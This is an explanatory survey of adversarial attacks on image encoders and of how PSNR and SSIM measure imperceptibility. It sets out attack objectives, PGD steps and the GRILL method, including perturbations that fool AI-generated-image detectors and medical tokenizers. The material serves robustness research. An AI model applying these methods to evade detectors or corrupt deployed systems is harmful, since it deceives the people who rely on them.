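# Measuring imperceptibility and representation change in adversarial attacks on image encoders

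## Image encoders and the distances an attack changes

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a set of numbers, called its latent representation, which other software uses in place of the picture. A search engine compares the representations of two photographs to judge whether they show the same building. An image generator alters a representation and converts the result back into pixels. An adversarial attack on an encoder uses an optimisation procedure to find small pixel changes that greatly change the representation while the picture looks the same to a person. To show that the picture looks the same, researchers usually report two scores, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Both compare the pixels of the original and attacked images without using the encoder, so they don't measure how much the representation changed.

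An encoder is a function E that maps an image x to z = E(x). The attacked image is x + δ, where the perturbation δ has one number for each colour value in the image. The form of z depends on the kind of encoder.

### Kinds of encoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses a picture and a decoder network that rebuilds it from the compressed numbers. In the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate. Together they define a Gaussian distribution over latent values. To get a single latent vector, the VAE draws standard Gaussian noise n and computes z = μ + σ ⊙ n, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Two runs on the same picture therefore give slightly different vectors. Researchers measuring how far an attack moved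 a VAE's representation must choose whether to compare the encoder's means or its distributions for the original and attacked pictures.

Latent diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion, also contain an autoencoder. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained the autoencoder first and then trained the generator to work entirely on its latent representations, because generating pixels directly takes far more computation. Here z is a small grid whose height and width are those of the picture divided by a fixed factor, with a few numbers, called channels, at each position. The widely used Stable Diffusion autoencoder, the SD-VAE, has a factor of 8 and 4 channels, so it encodes a 256 × 256 colour picture (196,608 values) as a 32 × 32 × 4 grid (4,096 values). Rombach and colleagues wanted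 the representation to leave out fine detail that people can barely perceive. If an encoder did this for every input, an imperceptible perturbation would not change its output. Attacks on these autoencoders succeed because real encoders do it only for ordinary pictures.

Other encoders serve no particular generator or task. CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2 on 10 billion images. Within each batch, training pairs every image with every text, and the encoder has to produce representations that distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. Developers download such an encoder, freeze its weights and train a small network, called the head, on top of it for their own purpose. The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces one vector for each. A pooled vector for the whole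 image suits classification and retrieval, while the patch vectors suit tasks such as segmentation, which marks out the objects in a scene. An attack can move one of these outputs more than the other, so a reported shift means little unless its author specifies which output was measured.

Some image generators now use general-purpose encoders. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced a generator's SD-VAE with a frozen DINOv2 and trained only a new decoder. *SlotDiT* (2026), a study of generators that represent a scene as separate objects, compares generators built on each encoder. The two encoders' representations remain very different. For a 256 × 256 picture, the base-size DINOv2 gives 256 patch vectors of 768 values, or 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture itself contains. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple linear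 classifier on each encoder's output to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It was 84.5 per cent accurate with DINOv2 and about 8 per cent with the SD-VAE. They conclude that the SD-VAE records local appearance and little of what the picture is about. A large shift in one space may therefore mean something quite different from a large shift in the other.

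### Budget, access and target

The budget ε limits the size of δ. Without it an attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, each value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An L2 budget caps the length of δ as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 lets an attacker turn one colour value from fully dark to fully bright, or change all 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 picture by about 0.002 each, which is less than one step. The same L2 budget therefore allows either a conspicuous dot or a faint haze, while the L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the dot.

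Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), a paper on protective perturbations and ways to remove them from images, gives 16/255 as a typical size. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, capped the change to each value at 8/255 and compared attacks at a PSNR of 40 decibels. For images of the same size, a fixed PSNR means a fixed L2 length of the change, and 40 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 steps out of 255.

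Access describes what the attacker knows. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between, and trains a substitute model, attacks it, and relies on the perturbation also working on the real model. These definitions are for attacks on a single model, but a system built on a public encoder has at least two parts, the encoder and a head. The attacker may have every weight of the encoder while knowing nothing about the head or even what the application does.

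Demchenko and colleagues attacked detectors that identify AI-generated images without a trained classifier. Such a detector passes a picture through the autoencoder of a known image generator and flags the picture as fake if it comes back nearly unchanged, since an autoencoder tends to reproduce its own generator's output more accurately than it reproduces photographs. The autoencoder is in effect the detector, and anyone who made the fake with an open model already has a copy of it. Calling the attack "white-box" is accurate only if one specifies that it is white-box with respect to the encoder.

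Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one must produce a particular wrong label. Pulfer and colleagues apply this distinction to representations, where an untargeted attack moves z far from its starting point in any direction, and a targeted attack moves z towards a chosen point, usually the representation of another image. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, illustrate the targeted kind with a hypothetical contract. The sender approves an innocent-looking scan, an autoencoder compresses it for transmission, and the recipient's decoder reconstructs a different document.

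### No label, no threshold

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, for example from "dog" to "cat", and fails otherwise, so two laboratories that run the same test can compare success rates. A latent attack changes the input image to move its representation, whatever any classifier does with the result, so its success can't be judged by a label change. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe this difficulty for autoencoders, where the attacker wants the greatest disruption for the least distortion of the input and "there is no sharp criterion for success".

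Suppose an attack moves a representation by a Euclidean distance of 12. Whether that is a lot depends on how far apart the encoder places ordinary pictures. The distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If an engineer multiplied every output of the encoder by ten and divided by ten before the head, the system would behave exactly as before, but the same attack would move the representation by 120.

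Researchers have worked around the missing threshold in several ways, each with a drawback. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran every targeted attack with 51 different weightings between two goals, keeping the input close to the original and bringing the output close to the target. They plotted the results as a curve and used the area under it to score the model's resistance. This score ranks models without determining whether any attack succeeded. An earlier method, which they review, trains a classifier on the latent representations and counts how often the attack fools it. This provides a criterion for success, but it requires labelled pictures and tests only whether the reconstruction belongs to the target's class (any seven, for example), when the attacker may have wanted one particular seven. Researchers can also measure an attack's effect on a real application, but the result then depends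 on the application.

That dependence matters less when an attack harms everything built on the encoder. Sharing an encoder creates this risk because every head receives the same z, so a perturbation that ruins z affects them all, including heads the attacker doesn't know about. Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks computed with and without a head on a small DINOv2 with two heads, all at 40 decibels. Before any attack, the classification head scored 96.3 per cent and the segmentation head scored 81.4 per cent, measured by the overlap between predicted and true object outlines. An attack computed through the segmentation head cut segmentation to 9.2 but left classification at 40.6. An attack on DINOv2's patch vectors, computed without either head, cut classification to 0.1 and segmentation to 11.6. The attack that ignored the heads was therefore almost as damaging to segmentation and far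 more damaging to classification.

Such an attack is mostly limited to the encoder it was made for, though. Pulfer and colleagues found that perturbations made for one encoder rarely worked on another, with no clear pattern. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for perturbations made on CLIP, which did little damage to image search with other models. Retraining also helps the defender if it changes the encoder enough. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations against the public DINOv2 and tried them on classifiers built from it. Accuracy was 0.2 per cent with the encoder frozen, 10.4 per cent after a light fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, and 92.4 per cent after fine-tuning of all the weights. "Every task built on the encoder" therefore means every task that uses those weights, or nearly those weights.

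### Input distance, latent shift and downstream effect

PaliGemma is a model that captions pictures and answers questions about them. It encodes each picture with a SigLIP encoder and passes the result to a language model. In one example, Pulfer and colleagues attacked a photograph that PaliGemma captioned "Three dogs on leashes sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant". They computed the perturbation using only the encoder. PaliGemma captioned the attacked photograph "A cat is eating a dead mouse on a table".

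Three quantities describe this event. The input distance is how far the attacked photograph's pixels are from the original's, here a PSNR of 40 decibels. The latent shift is how far SigLIP's output for the attacked photograph is from its output for the original. The attack acted on this shift directly, by turning the attacked photograph's representation away from the direction of the original's. The downstream effect is the change from dogs to a cat. The same shift could have a different effect in another system. For example, a search engine might return pictures of kitchens.

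None of the three distances determines the others. On the small DINOv2, a heavy blur lowered classification accuracy only from 96.3 to 94.5 per cent, and removing all colour did not lower it at all, although both changes are large and easy to see. An attack through the classification head lowered accuracy to zero with a small change to the image, at 40 decibels.

The detector experiments of Demchenko and colleagues also suggest that a larger latent shift does not always produce a larger downstream effect. They compared, at equal budgets, an attack that maximised the latent shift with one that maximised the error of the final reconstruction, which the detectors rely on. Under both attacks, with a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors generally did no better than chance at telling fakes from photographs, while the SSIM between original and attacked fakes stayed around 0.96 at 3/255. But the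 reconstruction attack was more effective than the latent attack. Against one detector, the latent attack stopped improving above 4/255, even though a larger budget can only widen the range of possible latent shifts. Some of the extra movement was evidently in directions that did not affect this detector.

### Two meanings of "latent attack"

Demchenko and colleagues call their method a latent space attack. The attacker edits pixels, which changes the latent representation. Other authors use nearly the same term for a procedure in which the attacker edits the latent representation directly and a decoder turns the result into an image.

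Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, considered an attacker who alters encoded images on their way from a sender to a receiver, who decodes them. They learned one vector that makes the decoder produce a smiling face when added to the VAE representation of almost any unsmiling one, and they subtracted the same vector to remove smiles. A separate classifier rated the altered faces as smiling with a confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for real smiling faces. The attack changes only the representation, so the input distance is zero. To be stealthy, the attack should produce a face that looks like any other decoded face, but that face should also differ visibly from the one the sender submitted.

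In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues used the SD-VAE to attack ordinary classifiers. They encoded a picture, adjusted its latent representation until the decoded version fooled a classifier, and penalised any pixel that strayed more than 16/255 from the original. Edits in the latent space tend to decode into smooth, broad changes, which carry over to unfamiliar classifiers better than pixel noise does. Perturbations computed on one classifier fooled a set of nine, including that one, 89.9 per cent of the time on average. One can measure the input distance between the original and the slightly altered picture as usual, but the attack succeeds when the label changes, and moving the SD-VAE's representation is a means to that end.

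The meaning of a high PSNR reported for a "latent attack" depends on which two pictures were compared. If the attack changes the input, the PSNR compares the original picture with the altered one given to the encoder. If the attack edits the latent representation directly, the only altered picture is the one the decoder produces. The claim that an invisible change to a picture can move its representation far is about attacks through the input, and from here on "latent attack" refers only to those.

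## How an attack moves the latent representation

An attacker who works through the input image solves an optimisation problem: they try to maximise or minimise an objective computed from the latent representation, subject to a limit on how much the image may change. The choice of objective and limit affects which later measurements are informative. For example, under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the PSNR cannot fall below about 30 decibels however much the representation changes, so reporting a PSNR of 32 decibels adds little information beyond the budget.

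### Matching the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and an unrelated guide image x*, and looked for a small perturbation that would give the source the guide's internal features. They worked with image classifiers, so E here stands for the classifier up to a chosen layer. They solved

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x*)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

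and usually set ε to 10/255. They chose the L-infinity limit because they thought it matched human vision better than the L2 length does, though they considered SSIM better still.

Earlier attacks had mostly aimed to change the label. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) later pointed out that attacking a network's final scores leaves it unclear what happens to the representation inside. Sabour and colleagues compared label attacks with attacks that match a guide image's representation, using the last layer before the class scores in the classifier CaffeNet. They counted the units that were active for both the original and the attacked image, as a share of those active for either. The overlap was 39 per cent after a label attack and 12 per cent after a guide attack, so the label attack changed the answer while leaving much more of the original representation in place.

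The guide-matching attack also moved the representation into a region where ordinary images lie. With ε = 10/255, it cut the distance to the guide to 12 per cent of its starting value on average. In 71 of 100 random pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. CaffeNet gave the attacked image the guide's class in 95 of 100 pairs, although the objective contained no labels. When Sabour and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the representations around each guide, the attacked images fitted it about as well as natural ones did. Images from label attacks did not fit in this way with the representations around their new positions.

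Researchers commonly explained label attacks by saying that networks are too nearly linear, so that many tiny pixel changes add up. Sabour and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image, E(x) + Jδ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives, which gives the rate at which each latent number changes with each colour value. Perturbations computed this way left the representation at least 80 per cent of the original distance from the guide, so linearity does not seem to explain the effect. They also attacked an untrained CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights and reached the same 12 per cent, which suggests that the architecture is partly responsible.

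The method failed on some handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, which needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible.

### Objectives for variational autoencoders

A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, the posterior q(z | x), so the attacker needs a distance between distributions. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes a first attempt to bring the decoded picture closer to a target picture, which only blurred the reconstruction. Matching the target's latent representation worked. Euclidean distance was good enough for ordinary autoencoders, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence worked better for VAEs. KL is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

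*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) gives the attack in two versions, one with a penalty on the perturbation and one with a hard limit:

minimise KL( q(z | x + δ) ‖ q(z | x*) ) + λ‖δ‖₂

minimise KL( q(z | x + δ) ‖ q(z | x*) ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c

For the usual Gaussian posterior with independent coordinates, the divergence is a sum over the latent coordinates j:

KL = Σⱼ [ ln(σ*ⱼ/σⱼ) + (σⱼ² + (μⱼ − μ*ⱼ)²) / (2σ*ⱼ²) − ½ ]

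where μ and σ belong to the attacked image and μ* and σ* to the target. The squared difference in means is divided by the target's variance, so the optimiser gains most by matching the coordinates where the target's posterior is narrow.

When the attack penalizes perturbation size, λ sets how much perturbation the attacker will accept for a given gain, and the size of δ differs from image to image. A latent distance therefore can't be interpreted without the size of the perturbation that produced it, which is why Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran their attacks at many weightings and plotted a curve. When the attack instead sets a hard limit on perturbation size, researchers can compare attacks under the same limit by latent shift alone.

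If the attacker has no target, the objective is to move the posterior away from where it started. KL gives different values depending on which distribution comes first, so some attackers maximise the symmetric version, which *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines as the average of the two orders:

SKL(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ q) + ½ KL(q ‖ p)

Another option is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, its square is ‖μₐ − μ‖² + ‖σₐ − σ‖², where the subscript a marks the attacked image. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) includes this distance among the standard objectives.

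The maximum-damage attack, which *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* also uses, works on the decoded output. If D is the decoder, and zₐ and z are samples from the posteriors of the attacked and original images, the attacker solves

maximise ‖D(zₐ) − D(z)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c

Here the attack directly optimises the damage to the reconstruction, and the latent shift is a by-product.

In early comparisons, attacking the latent representation directly worked best. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a study of three targeted attacks on VAEs: through a classifier placed on the latent representation, through the VAE's own training loss, and directly on the latent representation. The direct attack was the most effective, and the attack through the training loss was the slowest because it had to decode an image at every iteration. *Improving VAEs'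 Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) also calls the latent attack the most effective known at the time. But these comparisons concern targeted attacks, and the order can reverse when the attacker only wants to cause damage. In the detector experiments of Demchenko and colleagues, maximising the reconstruction error worked better than maximising the latent shift.

### Objectives for general-purpose encoders

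CLIP, DINOv2 and similar encoders output vectors, so the attacker can use simpler distances. One common objective is to maximise the Euclidean distance ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖. Another is to minimise the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings,

cos = E(x + δ) · E(x) / ( ‖E(x + δ)‖ ‖E(x)‖ )

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attack that led PaliGemma to caption three dogs as a cat used the cosine. Lengthening a vector without turning it increases the Euclidean distance and leaves the cosine unchanged, so the two objectives can lead to different perturbations from the same image and budget.

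Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked several autoencoders using Euclidean, Wasserstein and cosine objectives, arguing that no single distance is effective for every model. The cosine objective was the strongest on DiffAE, whose decoder is a diffusion model. On TC-VAE, a VAE trained to keep its latent coordinates statistically independent, the strongest of the existing attacks maximised the Euclidean distance between reconstructions.

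### One step of projected gradient descent

Attackers usually solve these problems by projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation in small steps. For the Euclidean objective L(δ) = ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², step k is

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇L(δₖ)) )

The attacker first encodes the current attacked image and subtracts the clean representation, which gives the latent shift so far. Backpropagation then turns this shift into a gradient with one number for each colour value:

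∇L(δₖ) = 2Jᵀ( E(x + δₖ) − E(x) )

where J is the Jacobian at the current attacked image. A positive entry means that raising that colour value would increase the shift. The sign function discards the size of each entry and keeps its direction, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same step size α.

Finally, the projection Π brings any value outside the permitted range back into it. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value that is 7 above its original would rise to 9 above, and the projection would return it to 8. A value that began at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum. With an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ if it exceeds the budget. To minimise the objective, as in a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

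At δ = 0 the latent shift is zero, so the gradient above is also zero and the attack would never start. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues therefore start from a little random noise. A targeted attack does not have this problem, because the clean image is already some distance from the target.

The attacker recomputes J at every step, so the perturbation can follow the curvature that Sabour and colleagues' linear approximation missed. Other optimisers, which vary in strength, fit the same scheme. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, and APGD adjusts α as it runs.

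### When the gradient fades

PGD depends on a usable gradient. A layer's weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors called singular values. If the largest singular value is many times the smallest, the layer is ill-conditioned. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's matrix in turn, so the gradient's components along directions with singular values near zero almost disappear. The attack then stalls at a weak perturbation, and the model appears more robust than it is.

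Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues address this with a method called GRILL, which an earlier version of their paper called ALMA. Let dᵢ be the distance between the attacked and clean activations after layer i of an autoencoder with n layers, and let d_out be the distance between its final outputs. The attacker solves

maximise d_out · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ₋₁) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

By the product rule, the gradient is

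(d₁ + … + dₙ₋₁) ∇d_out + d_out (∇d₁ + … + ∇dₙ₋₁)

If ill-conditioned layers make ∇d_out vanish, the other term can still guide the attack, because the gradients of the early layers pass through fewer matrices.

The GRILL paper compared its method with attacks that target only the latent representation or only the output, computing one perturbation for all images and measuring how far the reconstructions moved. On NVAE, a VAE with many ill-conditioned layers, GRILL increased this distortion by about 38 to 57 per cent. On DiffAE, where the ill-conditioning is concentrated in the encoder's last layer, the gain over the strongest existing attack was about 14 to 16 per cent. On two better-conditioned models, a β-VAE and a masked autoencoder, GRILL did about as well as existing attacks. These results fit the explanation, except that GRILL also gained up to 13 per cent on TC-VAE, which is fairly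 well conditioned.

GRILL was also tested on models protected by a defence from *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022). The defence uses repeated random sampling to move the encoder's latent vector towards values that are probable for the given image under the decoder. To support the defence, the paper proves that as the perturbation shrinks, the KL divergence between the exact posteriors of the clean and attacked images shrinks faster than the perturbation does. The encoder only approximates these posteriors. The proof also applies only to vanishingly small perturbations, so it sets no bound at a budget such as 8/255. When the defence was included in the optimisation, GRILL's advantage grew to as much as 102 per cent on NVAE and 78 per cent on the β-VAE, but it gained nothing on the masked autoencoder.

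It is less clear why the product helps. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that GRILL beat a plain sum of the layer distances on both NVAE and DiffAE, and they credit the factor d_out. But if ∇d_out is exactly zero, multiplying the remaining gradient by d_out changes its length but not its direction. Some of the advantage presumably comes from steps where ∇d_out is not zero, or from the extra weight that d_out gives to some batches of images when one perturbation is used for all batches. The researchers also tested giving less weight to ill-conditioned layers, which helped mainly on the worst-conditioned models.

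The perturbation budgets for DiffAE ranged from 0.21 to 0.30. Even if colour values run from −1 to 1, the wider of the two usual scales, this allows changes of 27 to 38 steps out of 255, well above the 16 steps typical of protective perturbations. The method's advantage was clearest at small budgets; at larger ones, the existing attacks caused comparable distortion.

### Crossing the boundaries of a codebook

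GRILL does not extend directly to encoders with discrete outputs. A discrete image tokenizer first computes a vector hᵢ for each position i, as other encoders do, and then replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. The index of that entry is the token. A small change in hᵢ usually leaves the token unchanged, and the token changes abruptly when a different entry becomes the nearest, so it has no useful gradient.

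Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, avoid the problem by attacking the vectors before this replacement:

maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack uses the same Euclidean objective as attacks on continuous encoders, and it needs neither labels nor the codebook. On three classifiers built from tokenizers, it often lowered accuracy nearly as much as an attack that used the labels and the whole classifier, though the gap was larger at small perturbation budgets.

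In a targeted version of the attack, they used a budget of 4/255 to match the vectors of a photograph of fruit to those of another image. A language model that used the tokenizer then described the photograph as a Samoyed resting among autumn leaves. Matching a target this way also moved the decoded picture towards the target. An attack on the label changed the predicted class but left the decoded picture close to the original, much as label attacks on CaffeNet had preserved more of the original representation.

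The number of changed tokens was a poor measure of an attack's success. In tests on two models that divide an image into 128 tokens, even attacks that failed to change the classification altered 125 or 126 tokens on average.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, separated the crossing of a boundary from movement beyond it. Their objective pushes each vector towards the nearest boundary at which its token would change. In one version the objective stops rewarding movement once the token has changed, while in the other it continues. They then trained a simple classifier on the tokenizer's output to make diagnoses from chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the averages at a budget of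 2/255:

| Tokenizer | Version of the attack | Tokens changed | Movement of the vectors | AUC (before attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | stops at the boundary | 99.3% | 21.6 | 0.868 (0.919) |
| MedITok | continues | 98.6% | 50.2 | 0.239 (0.919) |
| UniTok | stops at the boundary | 99.0% | 11.3 | 0.886 (0.907) |
| UniTok | continues | 99.0% | 22.8 | 0.721 (0.907) |
| VQ-16 | stops at the boundary | 96.7% | 35.9 | 0.864 (0.863) |
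| VQ-16 | continues | 98.0% | 75.3 | 0.836 (0.863) |
| FSQ | stops at the boundary | 96.5% | 1.7 | 0.764 (0.855) |
| FSQ | continues | 80.6% | 1.8 | 0.769 (0.855) |

On MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, both versions of the attack changed nearly every token, but only the one that continued past the boundary ruined the diagnoses. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on how far the representation moves past the boundary. They found the same in LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that uses MedITok. At a budget of 8/255, the attack that continued left 1 per cent of previously correct answers about scan type and body region intact, while the one that stopped left 98 per cent. Random noise with the same budget changed 75 per cent of the tokens and also left 98 per cent of the answers correct.

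Distance explains the harm within MedITok and UniTok, but moving the vectors far is not enough to cause harm in every tokenizer. On VQ-16, the attack that continued moved the vectors twice as far as the one that stopped, but the classifier's AUC fell by less than 0.03. On FSQ, which rounds each number to fixed levels instead of using a learned codebook, the two versions moved the vectors about equally far and did about equal harm.

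### Judging an attack by its own objective

An optimiser that maximises a latent distance will normally produce a large one, so that distance is the least independent evidence that the attack succeeded. It is still worth reporting, because a small value would suggest that the optimiser had stalled. The VQ-16 result shows that a large latent distance may imply little else. Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness, since an attack that maximises Euclidean distance is likely to beat a cosine attack when the score is Euclidean distance.

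Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues scored every attack in the GRILL experiments by the Euclidean change in the reconstruction. On the β-VAE, TC-VAE and the masked autoencoder, this score favoured GRILL because its objective included a distance between reconstructions and the latent attack's did not. On NVAE and DiffAE, decoding was so computationally demanding that they computed all the attacks from the encoder alone. No attack's objective included the change in the reconstruction on those two models, so GRILL's advantage over the latent attack there is stronger evidence.

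*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* also scores attacks with measures that are not part of the latent objective. It counts an attack as successful if MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM computed at several image scales, is close to 1 between the two input images and low between their reconstructions. For an encoder without a decoder, a researcher could check whether the attacked image's nearest neighbours have changed, or whether a classifier trained on the clean representations still recognises it.

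## What PSNR and SSIM compute

PSNR depends only on the size of the perturbation δ, while SSIM also depends on the part of the original image that δ changes. In the formulas below, colour values run from 0 to 1 and n is the number of values in the image, so n = 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

### PSNR and the length of the perturbation

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared entries of δ:

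MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n = ‖δ‖₂² / n

PSNR puts this error on a logarithmic scale, relative to the largest value a pixel can take, called the peak. With a peak of 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Rearranging gives the L2 length of the perturbation:

‖δ‖₂ = √n · 10^(−PSNR/20)

For images of the same size, PSNR is the L2 length of δ on another scale. Halving every entry of δ raises PSNR by 6 decibels. The conversion depends on n, so 40 decibels corresponds to an L2 length of 3.9 for a 224 × 224 image and 0.55 for a 32 × 32 image.

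Published results follow the formula closely. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on classifiers for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The formula gives a PSNR of 40.89 decibels for a perturbation that uses the whole budget, and the measured average was the same for PGD and for AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, on both datasets. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.25, the formula gives 63.8 decibels and the measured value was 63.7. The paper describes PSNR as basically an L2 measure.

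Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number of steps out of 255, which limits how a saved picture can reach a very high PSNR. Changing every value by one step gives a PSNR of 48.1 decibels, so a saved picture can reach 63.7 decibels only if fewer than 3 per cent of its values have changed. Saving would mostly remove a perturbation that spreads smaller changes over the whole picture. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect with an attack that stops right at a classifier's decision boundary. Many of its pictures returned to their original class after conversion to 8-bit files. A PSNR computed before saving may therefore describe a picture that no longer works as an attack once saved.

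### The floor set by an L-infinity budget

Under an L-infinity budget no entry of δ exceeds ε, so the MSE cannot exceed ε², and

PSNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(1/ε)

The lowest possible PSNR is 42.1 decibels when ε is 2/255, 36.1 at 4/255, 30.1 at 8/255 and 24.0 at 16/255. A perturbation reaches this minimum when it changes every colour value by the full ε, and sign-based attacks such as PGD come close.

With ε = 0.03, or 7.65 steps out of 255, the PSNR floor is 30.5 decibels, and Tran and colleagues measured averages between 30.8 and 31.3 on CIFAR-10. With half that budget on ImageNet, the floor is 36.5, and they measured 36.8 and 37.3. The budget alone is therefore enough to predict all these results to within one decibel.

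PSNR is more informative when another constraint also limits the attack. Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks capped at 8/255 at a PSNR of 40 decibels, where δ can be only about a third as long as the cap alone would allow.

### The three terms of SSIM

SSIM compares the two pictures window by window. For each window it uses the mean brightness of the original and the attacked picture (μₓ and μᵧ), their standard deviations (σₓ and σᵧ) and the covariance between them (σₓᵧ). Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, give the score of a window as the product of three terms:

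luminance = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

contrast = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

structure = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

The constants keep the fractions stable in dark or featureless windows. The usual choices are C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2, where L is the range of the pixel values. For values from 0 to 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. With this choice of C₃, the contrast and structure terms combine into one:

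contrast × structure = (2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

The recommended window is 11 × 11 pixels, weighted by a centred Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The final SSIM is the average over all window positions, and it equals 1 only when the two images are identical.

A little algebra shows how SSIM relates to PSNR. Let m be the mean of δ within a window and v its variance. Then

SSIM of the window = [1 − m² / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [1 − v / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

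The sum m² + v is the window's mean squared error, the same quantity PSNR uses. SSIM splits this error into the shift in brightness, m², and the variation around that shift, v. It then divides m² by the square of the local brightness and v by the square of the local contrast.

Suppose an attacker brightens a window uniformly by 8 steps out of 255. SSIM falls to 0.998 if the window is mid-grey, with a mean of 0.5, but to 0.89 if it is dark, with a mean of 0.05. The PSNR within the window is 30.1 decibels in both cases. Venkataramanan and colleagues connect SSIM's dependence on the starting brightness to Weber's law, under which the smallest change people notice is proportional to the starting level.

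### Noise in textured and flat windows

Most pixel-space perturbations look more like noise than like a brightness shift. Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance v within a window, and is uncorrelated with the picture, whose own variance there is s². The luminance term is then 1. The attacked window has variance s² + v, and its covariance with the original is s². Substituting these into the combined term gives

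SSIM of the window = (2s² + C₂) / (2s² + v + C₂)

If every value moves up or down by the full budget, v = ε². At 8/255, v is about 0.00098. A textured window with s = 0.2 has 2s² = 0.08, so v barely lowers SSIM, which is 0.99. A nearly flat window with s = 0.01, such as a patch of clear sky, has 2s² = 0.0002. Here v is almost as large as the rest of the denominator, and SSIM is 0.53.

| Budget ε | Lowest PSNR (dB) | Greatest L2 length at 224 × 224 | SSIM, textured window | SSIM, flat window |
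|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 | 3.0 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 | 6.1 | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 | 12.2 | 0.988 | 0.53 |
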